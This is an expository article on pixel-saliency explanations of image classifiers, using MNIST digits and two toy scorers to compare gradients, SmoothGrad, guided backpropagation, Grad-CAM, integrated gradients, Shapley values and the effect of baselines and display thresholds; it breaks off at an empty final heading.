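# Pixel-saliency explanations of image classifiers: how pixels are chosen and how thresholds change what is shown

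## Digit images, classifier scores and saliency maps

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a number for each label on a fixed list, such as "cat" or "fire engine". It calculates these numbers from thousands of pixel values, and a person who reads through the arithmetic learns very little about why "cat" scored highest. Pixel-saliency explanations are one attempt to make the reason clearer. A second program, the explainer, gives each pixel or region of the picture a weight for one chosen label. The full array of weights is the saliency map. Software then displays some of these weights as coloured patches over the picture, and these patches, or highlights, are what a person sees. Developers use them to debug models, and a doctor may see them next to a retinal scan that a network has graded.

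Highlighted pixels are usually read as the ones that were "important" to the classifier, which can mean at least four things. It can mean that the classifier's score would respond to a slight change in the pixel, that the score would drop if the pixel were covered, or that the pixel accounts for part of the difference in score between this image and a blank reference image. In one popular method, it means that the pixel's region has a large coefficient in a simple linear model that imitates the classifier near this image. For the same classifier and image, a pixel can be important in one of these senses and not in another, even if none of the explainers has a bug.

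### MNIST digits

Handwritten digits are convenient for studying saliency maps because the images are tiny and everyone knows what a 4 looks like. The standard collection is MNIST, which LeCun, Cortes and Burges describe in *THE MNIST DATABASE*. They built it from scans held by NIST, the US standards agency. Half the digits came from Census Bureau employees and half from high-school students, whose writing was harder to read. The collection has 60,000 images for training a classifier and 10,000 for testing it, and no writer appears in both sets.

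The original scans were pure black and white. LeCun and colleagues shrank each digit to fit a 20 by 20 pixel box, which blurred the edges into greys, and then placed the box in a 28 by 28 field with the ink's centre of mass in the middle. Each image is a list of 784 numbers from 0 (background) to 255 (full ink), which many programs rescale to run from 0 to 1. Since the ink fits within a box of 400 pixels, at least 384 pixels are background in every image, and usually far more. The makers treated the background as white, but most research papers show white digits on black, so "black background" below means pixels with the value 0.

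MNIST stopped being a hard classification problem long ago. The first entry in its makers' list of results is a simple linear classifier that got 12.0% of the test digits wrong. A 1998 convolutional network, LeNet-5, got 0.95% wrong, and by 2012 a committee of 35 such networks had reached 0.23%. Researchers still use it to study explanations; for example, *Null importance* (2026) compares five ways of computing pixel weights on MNIST.

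### From pixels to scores

A convolutional network turns the 784 numbers into ten, one per digit, through a series of layers. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) describes the standard design. The first layer holds a set of filters, each a small grid of numbers (7 by 7 in their network for photographs). The network slides each filter across the image, multiplies it with the patch underneath at each position and adds up the products. The sum is large where the patch resembles the filter's pattern, such as a horizontal edge. The network then replaces negative sums with zero. An optional pooling step keeps only the largest result in each small neighbourhood, which makes the exact position of a stroke matter less. Later layers do the same to the output of earlier ones, and the last few layers combine everything into one number per class. Training adjusts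 the numbers in the filters and the final layers, over many labelled images, until the correct class usually gets the highest number.

A random forest computes its ten numbers using a collection of decision trees, often hundreds, each grown on a random portion of the training data. Each tree applies a chain of yes/no tests, such as "is the pixel in row 14, column 10 brighter than 120?", that ends in a vote for a digit. In the simplest version, the forest's number for "4" is the share of trees that voted 4. A forest has no filters, and its numbers don't respond smoothly to brightness. Changing a pixel from 100 to 101 usually crosses no tree's cut-off, so every vote stays the same. An explainer that depends on smooth responses therefore cannot explain a forest, but one that only needs to feed in pictures and read off numbers can handle a forest as easily as a network.

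The numbers that a network computes for the classes, before any conversion, are raw scores. They can be negative and they have no natural upper limit. Most networks then convert them to probabilities with the softmax formula,

P_c = exp(S_c) / Σ_k exp(S_k),

where S_c is the raw score for class c and the sum runs over all the classes. The results lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. Suppose that only 4 and 9 are in play, with raw scores of 3 and 1. The probability of a 4 is then about 0.88. Now change the image in a way that lowers the raw score for 9 from 1 to −1 and leaves the score for 4 alone. The probability of a 4 rises to 0.98, although nothing in the picture counts any more strongly towards a 4 than it did before.

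An explainer can work on either the raw class score or the softmax probability, and published methods differ. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used raw scores. When generating artificial images to maximise a class, they noted that a search on the probability can succeed by lowering the other classes' scores, and the images were less clear when they tried it. Sundararajan, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Principled Visualizations for Deep Network Attributions*, explain the softmax probability, and point out that it includes the competition between labels, which helps show why the network gave one label and not another. Both choices seem reasonable, but a pixel that only counts against a 9 gets no weight for "4" if the explainer works on the raw score, and can get a lot if it works on the probability.

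The probability also flattens out near 0 and 1. With raw scores of 12 and 2, the probability of a 4 is 0.99995, and one more unit of raw score for the 4 adds only about 0.00003.

### What a gradient is

If brightening one pixel of a digit image from 100 to 101 raises the classifier's raw score for "4" from 5.00 to 5.02, the score has risen at a rate of about 0.02 per grey level of that pixel. If the score had fallen, the rate would be negative. The gradient is the list of all 784 such rates, one per pixel (strictly, the values that the rates approach as the change in brightness shrinks towards zero). In a neural network, backpropagation, which is also used in training, computes all the rates in a single backward pass, so the classifier doesn't have to be rerun for each pixel. The rates describe how the score responds only to very small changes in the image, so a rate of 0.02 does not guarantee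 that brightening the pixel by 100 grey levels would add 2 to the score, and it might add nothing.

### A short history

Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues made an early attempt to use gradients as explanations on digits in *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (2009, published in a journal in 2010). They defined the "explanation vector" of an input as the gradient of a class probability. They used 16-by-16 digit images from the US Postal Service rather than MNIST, and the task was to tell 2 from 8. Their classifier returned only a decision, not a probability, so they trained a smoother classifier to imitate it and used the gradient of that one. The two classifiers disagreed on 2% of the test digits. For several 2s, the vector picked out blank places where an 8 would have had ink. It did the same for a dash included among the 2s by mistake.

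Baehrens and colleagues also cite work from 2008 by Marko Robnik-Šikonja and Igor Kononenko, who left out features and measured how much the prediction changed. In November 2013 Zeiler and Fergus did something similar with photographs. They slid a grey square over the image and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position, a technique now called occlusion. A month later Simonyan and colleagues published gradient maps for a network trained on ImageNet, a collection of over a million labelled photographs.

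Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced LIME in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). LIME cuts the image into segments (groups of adjacent similar pixels), greys out random selections of them, and fits a linear model to the probabilities the classifier returns. They designed it to work on any classifier, including random forests. Occlusion and LIME are both still in use, and are among the methods that the benchmark *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) runs on convolutional networks and on vision transformers, a newer design.

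### Weights and highlights

All of these methods produce an array of numbers, which someone must then turn into a picture. People often treat these two steps as one. Sundararajan and colleagues stress that people see only the picture, not the numbers behind it. Their paper gives three reasons why an explanation may puzzle its reader: the model may work differently from a person, the explainer may distort what the model does, or the picture may distort the explainer's numbers, which is the only one of these problems that a better picture can fix.

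The rule for displaying regions can change what a saliency map shows even when the classifier and the weights stay the same. Suppose an explainer gives five regions of a digit the weights 0.40, 0.35, 0.06, 0.05 and −0.30. If the display keeps the two largest weights, the viewer sees two patches. If it keeps every weight above 0.055, the viewer sees three. If it keeps the three largest by absolute value, the viewer also sees three, but one is the region that counted against the label, shown in the same colour as the others.

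Published figures differ in which values they show and how. Baehrens and colleagues drew negative entries in black and positive ones in white. Simonyan and colleagues kept only the size of each rate, so a pixel that would raise the score looks the same as one that would lower it. For photographs, Ribeiro and colleagues showed only segments with positive weight, from a model limited to ten segments, and greyed out the rest. On MNIST, *Distribution-Based Feature Attribution for Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier* (2025) shows the 100 pixels with the highest weights, about 13% of the image. A fixed count is easy to compare across methods, but it gives a map with ten large weights and 774 negligible ones as many highlights as a map with a hundred large ones.

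### Two small scorers

It is hard to say whether a saliency map of a trained network is right, because nobody has an independent list of the pixels the network depends on. *Hide&Seek* (2026) partly addresses this by restricting MNIST to 3s and 8s. These digits differ mainly in the arcs on the left, which an 8 has and a 3 lacks, so a good map should pick out the arcs. That is a sensible guess for a classifier with 99% accuracy, but the classifier may depend on other pixels. If the classifier is a formula short enough to write down, we can see which pixels it depends on, and two such formulas will serve as test cases for the explainers.

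Scorer one separates 4s from 9s. It takes three measurements from the image, each running from 0 (no ink) to 1 (full ink). A and B are two strokes that both digits share, say the long upright and the crossbar. C is the gap at the top, which an open 4 leaves blank and a 9 closes. The raw score for "4" is

2A + B − 3C.

A 4 has A = B = 1 and C = 0, so it scores 3. A 9 has ink in all three places and scores 0.

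The gap exists because blank pixels can be evidence. *Explanations based on the Missing* (Dhurandhar, Chen and colleagues, 2018) mainly argues that an explanation should include what is absent, even though it treats MNIST's black background, naturally coded as zero, as the absence of signal. In its example, a network classifies a digit as a 3, and a short horizontal line at the top would turn it into a 5. The line's absence is part of why the image counts as a 3, though there is no ink in that spot to highlight. In scorer one, C corresponds to the missing line.

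Scorer two has two strokes and no gap. Its raw score is

min(1, A + B),

the smaller of 1 and A + B. The image under study has both strokes, A = B = 1, and scores 1. An image with only one of them would also score 1, and an image with neither would score 0, so either stroke suffices. The example comes from Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, who drew it as a tiny network with two inputs. They call the behaviour saturation: once the inputs add up to 1, more input does not raise the output any further.

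## Gradients: how the score responds to a small change in a pixel

A gradient map arranges the gradient's 784 rates as a 28 by 28 picture. For a class c and an image x, it is

M_c(x) = ∂S_c(x)/∂x,

where S_c is usually the raw score. Simonyan and colleagues arrived at this definition by way of a linear classifier, which multiplies each pixel value by a fixed coefficient and adds up the results. The size of a pixel's coefficient is then an obvious measure of how much the pixel matters. A deep network has no fixed coefficients, but very close to any one image a linear function imitates its score well, and the gradient supplies that function's coefficients. The largest entries belong to the pixels that need to change least to move the score most.

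### One backward pass

To compute the map, the software runs the classifier forwards and keeps every intermediate value. It then works back from the score to the image, finding how fast the score responds to each value in each layer. Ayyar, Benois-Pineau and Zemmari (2021), in *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks*, set out the rule for each kind of layer. At a convolutional layer, the rates go back through the same filters, flipped. A ReLU (rectified linear unit), which replaces negative values with zero, passes a rate back only where its input was positive, because a small change to a negative input leaves the output at zero. Max-pooling passes the rate back to the position that held the largest value. Training uses the same procedure but does not compute rates for the pixels, because it changes the filters and not the image.

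### Signs on a black background

Simonyan and colleagues kept only the absolute values of the gradients. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) found in *SmoothGrad* that this often gives a clearer picture for photographs. They suggest this is because a dark ball on a bright background and a bright ball on a dark one produce gradients with opposite signs, even though the object is the same.

MNIST digits are always white on black, so the sign of a pixel's gradient has a consistent meaning. On a pixel with ink, a positive gradient means that the ink helps the class, and a negative one means that the score would rise if the ink faded. On a blank pixel, a positive gradient means that adding ink would help, and a negative one means that it would hurt, so the blank is itself evidence for the class. A map of absolute values does not distinguish these four cases.

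Baehrens and colleagues tested the gradient's signs by editing images of digits. They changed 2s in equal steps along the gradient towards "8", and 8s towards "2". Adding the missing strokes was enough to turn some 2s into 8s, but others also needed existing ink removed. Some 8s never became 2s. Every step used the gradient computed at the starting image, which may not hold several steps away.

### Raw score or probability

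If the explainer works on the softmax probability P_c instead of the raw score, the gradient becomes

∂P_c/∂x = P_c(1 − P_c) × (∂S_c/∂x − R),

where R is the average of the other classes' raw-score gradients, each counted in proportion to its probability. With only a 4 and a 9 in play, R is the gradient of the 9's raw score.

The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when p is 0.5, about 0.1 when p is 0.88, and about 0.00005 when p is 0.99995. The gradient for a confidently classified digit can therefore be thousands of times smaller than the gradient for an uncertain one. The factor is the same for every pixel in an image, so it doesn't change their order, and a display that stretches each map over its own full colour range hides it. It does matter when one fixed cut-off is applied to many images. It also matters when gradients are averaged over several images, because the images classified least confidently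 then dominate the average. At extreme confidence, rounding can also turn the whole map into zeros.

Subtracting R does change the order. A pixel that raises the scores for 4 and 9 equally has a weight in the raw-score map and none in the probability map. Lerma and Lucas (2023) use this to argue for the probability in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*. Adding the same amount to every raw score leaves all the probabilities unchanged, even if the amount varies from image to image. Two trained networks can therefore return identical probabilities for an image and all nearby images, yet have very different raw-score maps. It is hard to see how both maps could be good explanations of the same behaviour.

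Experimental evidence, however, favors explaining raw scores. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) tests whether maps locate a trigger pattern that affects the classifier. Gradient methods gave markedly different results for the two kinds of score and located the trigger better when explaining raw scores. Lerma and Lucas themselves recommend raw scores for methods whose gradients tend to vanish.

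### The two scorers

Scorer one, 2A + B − 3C, has the gradient (2, 1, −3). The empty gap at the top of the 4 (C) ranks first by absolute value, ahead of the upright and the crossbar. This makes sense because filling the gap would lower the score from 3 to 0, a bigger drop than erasing either stroke would cause. A display of only positive weights would show the two strokes but not the gap.

The gradient is also (2, 1, −3) for an image of a 9 and for a blank image, because the formula is linear. The map for "4" is therefore identical for the image of a 4, which scores 3, and the image of a 9, which scores 0. If the gradient is taken of the probability instead of the score, the two maps differ only in strength. For example, if the raw score for "9" stays at zero, the image of a 4 has a 0.95 probability of being a "4" and a gradient of about (0.09, 0.05, −0.14), while the image of a 9 has a probability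 of 0.5 and a gradient of (0.5, 0.25, −0.75).

A gradient map shows the weight of each pixel rather than each whole stroke, which can change which stroke looks more important. Suppose the score is 2A + B, where A is the average ink over 20 pixels of the upright and B is the average over 5 pixels of the crossbar. Each upright pixel then has a weight of 2/20 = 0.1, and each crossbar pixel has a weight of 1/5 = 0.2. The crossbar looks stronger on the map, even though as a whole it has half the upright's weight in the score.

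When both strokes are present, the second scorer, min(1, A + B), produces a blank gradient map. A + B is 2, so a slight change to either stroke leaves the sum far above 1 and the score at 1. Both rates of change are therefore zero, even though erasing both strokes together lowers the score from 1 to 0.

Baehrens and colleagues also encountered zero gradients. Where the probability is at a peak, they suggest looking at second derivatives, which show how quickly it falls in each direction. That doesn't help with scorer two, because its score is constant near the image and so the second derivatives are also zero.

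Saturation also happens in large networks. *Gradients of Counterfactuals* (2016) scaled the brightness of photographs from zero up to their actual values and tracked the score of the top label in Inception, a network trained on photographs. The score flattened out, even for images whose final score was well below 1. The paper hypothesizes that the gradients of important features fade only after the network has learned those features well. If so, a gradient map is most likely to miss the features that the network has learned best.

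A gradient map shows which pixels would move the score if changed slightly, but not how much each pixel contributes to the score. In scorer one, the 4's score of 3 is made up of 2 from the upright and 1 from the crossbar. The gap contributes nothing, even though it has the largest rate. In scorer two, the score is 1 although both rates are 0. Integrated gradients averages gradients along a path from a baseline to the image in an attempt to divide up the score itself.

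### Why raw maps look noisy

Gradient maps of trained networks tend to look speckled, with a denser patch near the object. The speckle may accurately show that the network responds to scattered pixels.

Smilkov and colleagues suspected that the rates themselves were fluctuating sharply. They moved a photograph in small steps towards a slightly noisier copy that looks the same to a person. The network gave the right label at every step, but the rates for a single pixel changed sharply, even relative to the largest rate in the map. We would expect this from a network of ReLUs, because its score is made of linear pieces and the rates can jump where two pieces meet. *Imbalanced Node Classification Beyond Homophilic Assumption* (2023) gives a minimal example, the function max(0, x − 5), whose rate jumps from 0 to 1 as x passes 5. A deep network has many of these boundaries, and a tiny change to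 the image can cross a lot of them.

In *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?*, Kim, Seo and colleagues (2019) attribute the noise to the network's failure to filter out irrelevant features. They covered the upper left corner of every training image in CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, with a 10 by 10 patch of random pixels. The patch could not help to predict the label, and a network trained on these images was about as accurate as one trained without the patch. Its gradient maps were still nonzero on the patch. The experiment shows that a network can respond to pixels that are useless for its task, so a highlighted pixel is not necessarily informative. Kim and colleagues conclude that gradient maps can be "untruthful", which seems too strong, because a nonzero gradient on the patch correctly indicates that the score would move if those pixels changed slightly.

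The amount of speckle also depends on how the network was trained. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi, 2026) compared ordinary training with adversarial training, which uses images altered to cause errors. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale clothing images, adversarial training raised the Gini index of the gradient maps from 0.54 to 0.74, where a higher value means the weight is concentrated in fewer pixels. But the maps became less stable relative to changes in the network's outputs, and accuracy on ordinary images fell from 89.9% to 79.9%. Blurring the network's intermediate values during adversarial training recovered part of the lost stability. The cleaner map explains a different, less accurate classifier, so it doesn't help explain the original one.

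### SmoothGrad

Smilkov and colleagues' remedy, SmoothGrad, leaves the classifier alone. It makes n copies of the image, adds fresh random noise to every pixel of each copy, computes a gradient map for each copy, and averages the maps:

M̂_c(x) = (1/n) Σ_i M_c(x + ε_i),

where ε_i is the noise in copy i, drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. Rates that flip from one copy to the next mostly cancel, and rates that persist remain.

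The user has to choose the noise level, σ, and the number of noisy copies, n. The paper expresses σ as a share of the range between the image's lowest and highest pixel values, so 10% noise on an MNIST digit has a standard deviation of about 25 grey levels. On photographs, 10% to 20% noise gave the best balance between a clean map and keeping the image's structure, though the best level varied between images. More copies gave smoother maps, with little visible change beyond 50. Each copy needs its own backward pass, so 50 copies take about 50 times as much computation as a plain gradient map.

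For the digit experiments, Smilkov and colleagues used a small convolutional network from a TensorFlow tutorial. They applied a range of noise levels to five MNIST digits, each time averaging the gradient maps from 100 noisy copies. They also compared networks trained with and without noise, each explained with and without SmoothGrad. Training with noise made the maps cleaner even without SmoothGrad, and using both gave the most coherent maps of the four combinations. One plausible reason is that a network trained only on clean digits had no speckled backgrounds in its training data, so its gradients on noisy copies describe its behaviour on unfamiliar images.

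The researchers judged all of these results by eye, and they acknowledge that the sharpening could have causes other than the one they propose. A person would prefer a map with its highlights on the digit because it is easier to read, even if the network actually depended on scattered background pixels.

SmoothGrad gives (2, 1, −3) for scorer one, as before, because every copy has the same gradient. For scorer two, if the noise changes A and B independently with a standard deviation of 0.2, their sum falls below 1 in about one copy in 5,000, so 50 copies will almost certainly all give zero. With a standard deviation of 0.5, the sum falls below 1 in about 8% of copies, and each stroke gets an average rate of about 0.08. Noise can reveal a saturated feature only if it is strong enough to bring the feature out of saturation, and copies with that much noise may not look much like the original.

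### Guided backpropagation

Changing the backward pass can also produce a clean map. *Striving for Simplicity* (Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2014) introduced guided backpropagation, which combines the ordinary gradient with Zeiler and Fergus's "deconvolution" method. At each ReLU, the ordinary gradient method sets the backward signal to zero where the forward input was negative, while deconvolution sets it to zero where the signal itself is negative. Guided backpropagation applies both rules. The table shows all three methods on made-up numbers for three units.

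| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value going forwards | 2 | −1 | 3 |
| Rate coming back | 0.5 | 0.7 | −0.4 |
| Passed on by the gradient | 0.5 | 0 | −0.4 |
| Passed on by deconvolution | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Passed on by guided backpropagation | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

Springenberg and colleagues point out that the result is not a true gradient. They blocked the negative rates to remove units that lower the activity they wanted to visualise. The pictures are much sharper than gradient maps, with clear outlines instead of speckle.

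The sharpness comes largely from the input image. In *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) proved that in a three-layer convolutional network with a large number of random, untrained filters, guided backpropagation approximately returns the input image, whichever class is being explained. Intuitively, a filter produces a positive value only on a patch that it resembles at least slightly, so averaging many random filters that responded positively to the same patch cancels their unrelated parts and leaves something like the patch. In the true gradient, about half of these filters enter with a minus sign, so the patches cancel as well. Guided backpropagation discards the negative terms, and the remaining patches combine into an approximate copy of the image.

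In a trained network the copy is only partial, because early filters respond mainly to edges. Patches without edges drop out, and the result resembles a line drawing. Nie and colleagues tested how much the maps depend on the chosen class, using VGG-16, a widely used network for photographs. For each of 10,000 ImageNet images, they picked two classes at random and measured the distance between the two maps, which was much larger for the ordinary gradient than for guided backpropagation. They also altered a photograph of a panda very slightly, so that the network labelled it "busby", a kind of fur hat. The alteration changed the gradient map a great deal but barely changed the guided map.

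Saliency methods that trace edges can be especially misleading on digits. An MNIST image is a bright shape on an empty background, so such a method will draw a neat 4 from an image of a 4, whatever the network does with that image. The result looks like what people hope to see in a good explanation.

### Grad-CAM

In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) accepted a loss of detail to get saliency maps that change with the class. Their method follows the gradient back only to the last convolutional layer, not to the pixels. This layer holds one feature map for each filter, a small grid of values that are large where the filter's pattern occurred.

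Write A^k for feature map k and Z for its number of cells. Grad-CAM first computes the gradient of the raw score with respect to every cell and averages it over the grid, which gives one coefficient per feature map:

α_k = (1/Z) Σ_ij ∂S_c/∂A^k_ij.

It then adds up the feature maps, each multiplied by its coefficient, and replaces negative totals with zero:

L_c = ReLU(Σ_k α_k A^k).

Finally, the software enlarges this grid to the size of the image by bilinear interpolation, which sets each new pixel to a weighted average of the neighbouring cells.

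Grad-CAM generalises class activation mapping (CAM), which works only on networks that average each final feature map into a single number and compute the class scores directly from those averages. In such a network, each cell in the last layer contributes a definite share of the raw score, and CAM's map shows these shares, not the contributions of individual pixels. Grad-CAM gives the same map, up to a constant factor, before it removes negative values. For other networks, Grad-CAM's coefficients are only a linear approximation, and they shrink to zero if the score is saturated.

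Selvaraju and colleagues removed the negative values because they wanted only features that count towards the class, and expected negative areas to belong to other objects in the picture. Without this step, the maps sometimes spread beyond the object and located it less accurately. Removing negative values is reasonable for a photograph of a cat next to a dog, but it suits scorer one badly. Imagine a network with one feature map for each of the scorer's three measurements, active wherever there is ink. For a 4, the feature map for the gap contains only zeros, so it adds nothing to the total. For a 9, that map is active but has a negative coefficient, so the last step removes the result. The gap has the largest rate in the formula, yet it could appear only if the network had a filter that responds to blank space.

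The choice between raw score and probability also affects Grad-CAM. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) proves that Grad-CAM on the probability, before negative values are deleted, combines the raw-score maps of all the classes, subtracting the other classes' maps from the target's. A region that supports both the 4 and the 9 can therefore be prominent in the raw-score map and disappear from the probability map.

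Averaging the gradient over the grid also loses information. Suppose a feature map has 49 cells and the score responds to only one of them, at a rate of 4.9. The average is 0.1, and Grad-CAM applies it wherever the feature is active, including in the 48 cells that don't affect the score. Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues (2026), in *SVD-Fusion CAM*, argue that this is most harmful for small targets, such as tumours in brain scans, because averaging blends a narrow region into its surroundings. They also stress that no map can show detail finer than one cell of the layer it comes from. When they combined layers of different resolution, the share of maps whose brightest point fell on the target rose by 21 percentage points for the smallest objects and by 1 point for the largest.

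To add detail, Selvaraju and colleagues proposed Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the enlarged Grad-CAM map by a guided backpropagation map, pixel by pixel. The product changes with the class because of the Grad-CAM map, but its fine lines come from guided backpropagation, so Nie and colleagues' finding applies to them. Stripes on a highlighted cat may therefore appear because they are in the photograph, even if the network did not use them.

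For photographs, the last convolutional layer of VGG-16 has 14 by 14 cells, which is enough to tell a cat from a dog on the other side of the picture. For a 28 by 28 image of a digit, a network that halves the grid twice before its last convolutional layer has only 7 by 7 cells in that layer. Grad-CAM therefore computes 49 numbers and interpolates them over 784 pixels. Each cell is 4 pixels wide, about as wide as a thick pen stroke, and the digit spans about five cells in each direction. The gap at the top of an open 4 may occupy one or two cells, which also contain parts of the strokes on either side.

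The cells are even less precise than their size suggests. If all three convolutional layers in this network use 3 by 3 filters, the value in one cell depends on a patch of 18 by 18 pixels, so ink well outside a highlight can strengthen it. An earlier layer would give a finer grid, but its filters respond to simpler patterns that are less informative about the class. If someone feeds a 28 by 28 digit to VGG-16 without enlarging it, four halvings reduce the grid to a single cell, so the Grad-CAM map is one uniform colour.

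## Contributions measured from a baseline image

Explainers that divide up a score always need a baseline, a reference image that stands for "no information". They give each pixel a share of the difference between the image's score and the baseline's score. For example, scorer one gives a 4 a score of 3, and splitting that score into 2 for the upright and 1 for the crossbar uses a blank image as the baseline.

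### Gradient times input

The simplest method multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's value:

w_i = x_i × ∂S_c(x)/∂x_i.

For scorer one and a 4, this gives 2 for the upright, 1 for the crossbar and 0 for the gap, which add up to 3. Shrikumar and colleagues point out that the formula has an implicit baseline. The value x_i is the difference between the pixel and zero, so the baseline is an image of zeros.

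Multiplying the gradient by the input doesn't help with saturation, because scorer two's zero gradients stay zero. The weights can also jump. Shrikumar and colleagues give the example of a score max(0, x − 10). As x rises past 10, its weight jumps from 0 to slightly more than 10, although the score is barely above zero. The difference is the constant −10 in the formula, which no pixel map shows.

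### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, average the gradient along a path instead of taking it only at the image. The path runs in a straight line from the baseline x′ to the image x. With a black baseline, this amounts to fading the digit in from black. Each pixel's weight is

w_i = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂S_c(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα,

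where α is the fraction of the path covered so far. In practice, software averages the gradient over a finite number of points on the path.

This solves the problem with scorer two, min(1, A + B). At fraction α of the path, both strokes have strength α, so their sum is 2α. In the first half of the path, the sum is below 1 and the score rises at a rate of 1 with each stroke. In the second half, the score stays at 1, so both rates are 0. The average rate for each stroke is 0.5, so each gets a weight of 0.5, and the weights add up to the full score of 1.

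The weights always add up in this way, for the following reason. Over a short step along the path, pixel i changes by (x_i − x′_i)Δα. The change in the score is approximately the sum, over all pixels, of each pixel's change times its gradient. If we add up these changes over the whole path, we get the total change in the score. If we add up one pixel's part of them, we get that pixel's weight. The approximation becomes exact as the steps shrink, so

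Σ_i w_i = S_c(x) − S_c(x′).

The pixel contributions add up to the difference between the classifier's scores for the image and the baseline, a property called completeness. This follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus, applied along the line between the two images. Sundararajan and colleagues found that computing gradients at 20 to 300 points on that line usually brings the sum within 5% of the true difference. They advise developers to check the sum and use more points if it is off.

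Completeness alone is a weak requirement, since an explainer that gave the whole difference in score to the top-left pixel would satisfy it. Sundararajan and colleagues therefore add further axioms. Two networks that compute the same function should get the same weights, and a pixel that cannot affect the score should get zero. If two pixels play interchangeable roles and have the same values in both the image and the baseline, they should get equal weights. Weights computed along many paths other than the straight line satisfy the first two of these axioms, but only the straight line always satisfies the third.

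*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that several other sets of axioms lead to the same method, which strengthens the case for it, but that each set restricts the candidate methods in advance. None of the axioms above determines which baseline to use.

### Shapley values

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a team's winnings among the players. Here the players are pixels. Start with the baseline image, switch the pixels to their real values one at a time in some order, and record how much the score changes at each switch. A pixel's Shapley value is its average change over all possible orders:

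w_i = Σ_T [ |T|! (n − |T| − 1)! / n! ] × ( v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T) ).

In this formula, n is the number of pixels, T runs over all sets of pixels that leave out i, and v(T) is the score when the pixels in T have their real values and the rest have their baseline values. The factor in square brackets is the share of orders in which exactly the pixels in T come before i. The changes add up to S_c(x) − S_c(x′) in every order, so their averages do too.

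For scorer two with a black baseline, whichever stroke is added first raises the score from 0 to 1, and the other adds nothing. Each stroke is first in half the orders, so its average contribution is 0.5, the same value that integrated gradients gives.

The two methods can also disagree. For example, the score min(A, B) needs both strokes. For a digit with a faint upright (A = 0.5) and a full crossbar (B = 1), integrated gradients gives the entire score of 0.5 to the upright, because the fainter stroke limits the score all along the path. The Shapley values are 0.25 each, because the score rises only when the second stroke is added, whichever it is. Sundararajan and colleagues compare the methods on the same function and find it "somewhat subjective" to prefer either result. That seems right, since integrated gradients identifies the stroke that limited the score, while the Shapley value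 splits the credit for a joint effect.

Exact Shapley values can't feasibly be computed for a whole digit, which has 784! orders. Software such as SHAP estimates them by sampling, but a single order still takes hundreds of runs of the classifier if the software switches pixels one by one. The classifier must also score mixtures of image and baseline. Halfway through a random order, a 4 on a black baseline is a scatter of disconnected dots unlike anything in MNIST, and the network's scores for such images may be erratic. Sundararajan and colleagues suspect this could distort the weights.

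### DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation

Shrikumar and colleagues' DeepLIFT runs the network on both the image and the baseline and records how much each unit's value differs. It then divides the difference in score among the pixels in one backward pass. At a ReLU, its basic rule replaces the gradient with the change in output divided by the change in input. In scorer two, the sum A + B rises from 0 to 2 while the score rises from 0 to 1, so the ratio is 0.5 and each stroke gets 0.5.

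Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the score back through the network one layer at a time, dividing each unit's amount among the inputs that produced it. Shrikumar and colleagues note that LRP's original rules give the same result as gradient times input, up to a scaling factor, so LRP has the same implicit baseline of zeros.

DeepLIFT and LRP are fast, but their results depend on how the network computes its score, not only on the score itself. Sundararajan and colleagues built two small networks whose outputs match for every input. DeepLIFT and LRP assigned different contributions to the same inputs in the two networks, while integrated gradients assigned the same contributions in both.

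### Black, grey and white baselines

Scorer one, 2A + B − 3C, is linear, so integrated gradients, Shapley values and DeepLIFT's basic rule all give the same weights. To get a measurement's weight, subtract its baseline value from its value in the image and multiply by its coefficient. The table shows the weights for the same image of a 4 (A = B = 1, C = 0) with three uniform baselines.

| Baseline | Baseline's score | Upright (A) | Crossbar (B) | Gap (C) | Sum |
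|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Mid-grey (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 3 |
| White (1, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

Changing the baseline from black to white moves the credit from the strokes to the gap, even though the classifier and the image stay the same. If we start from black, we make a 4 by drawing two strokes, so the strokes get the credit. If we start from white, the strokes are already there and we make a 4 by clearing the gap, so the gap gets the credit. All three rows are correct, but each measures contributions from a different baseline.

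Sundararajan and colleagues say a good baseline should have a score near zero and convey a complete absence of signal. All three baselines in the table meet the first criterion. The second is meant to rule out images that happen to score zero but have content of their own. For object recognition, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a black image. They say random noise would also convey an absence of objects, but black may show edges more cleanly. Shrikumar and colleagues suggest asking "what am I interested in measuring differences against?" For MNIST, they also chose black because it is the background.

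A black image is a reasonable baseline for the absence of a cat. On MNIST, however, black pixels also help distinguish digits. A 4 is black in a place where a 9 has ink, so an all-black image contains a lot of evidence against particular digits. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) argues more generally that black or grey patches look empty to people but still carry information for a network, and that what counts as empty depends on the network and its training data.

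The choice of baseline also matters for photographs. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) ran integrated gradients on 500 ImageNet photographs with three baselines and scored the maps with a test that adds and removes pixels. Changing only the baseline raised the score from 0.156 with an image of zeros to 0.272 with the average colour and 0.304 with a blurred copy of the photograph.

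### What a black baseline hides on MNIST

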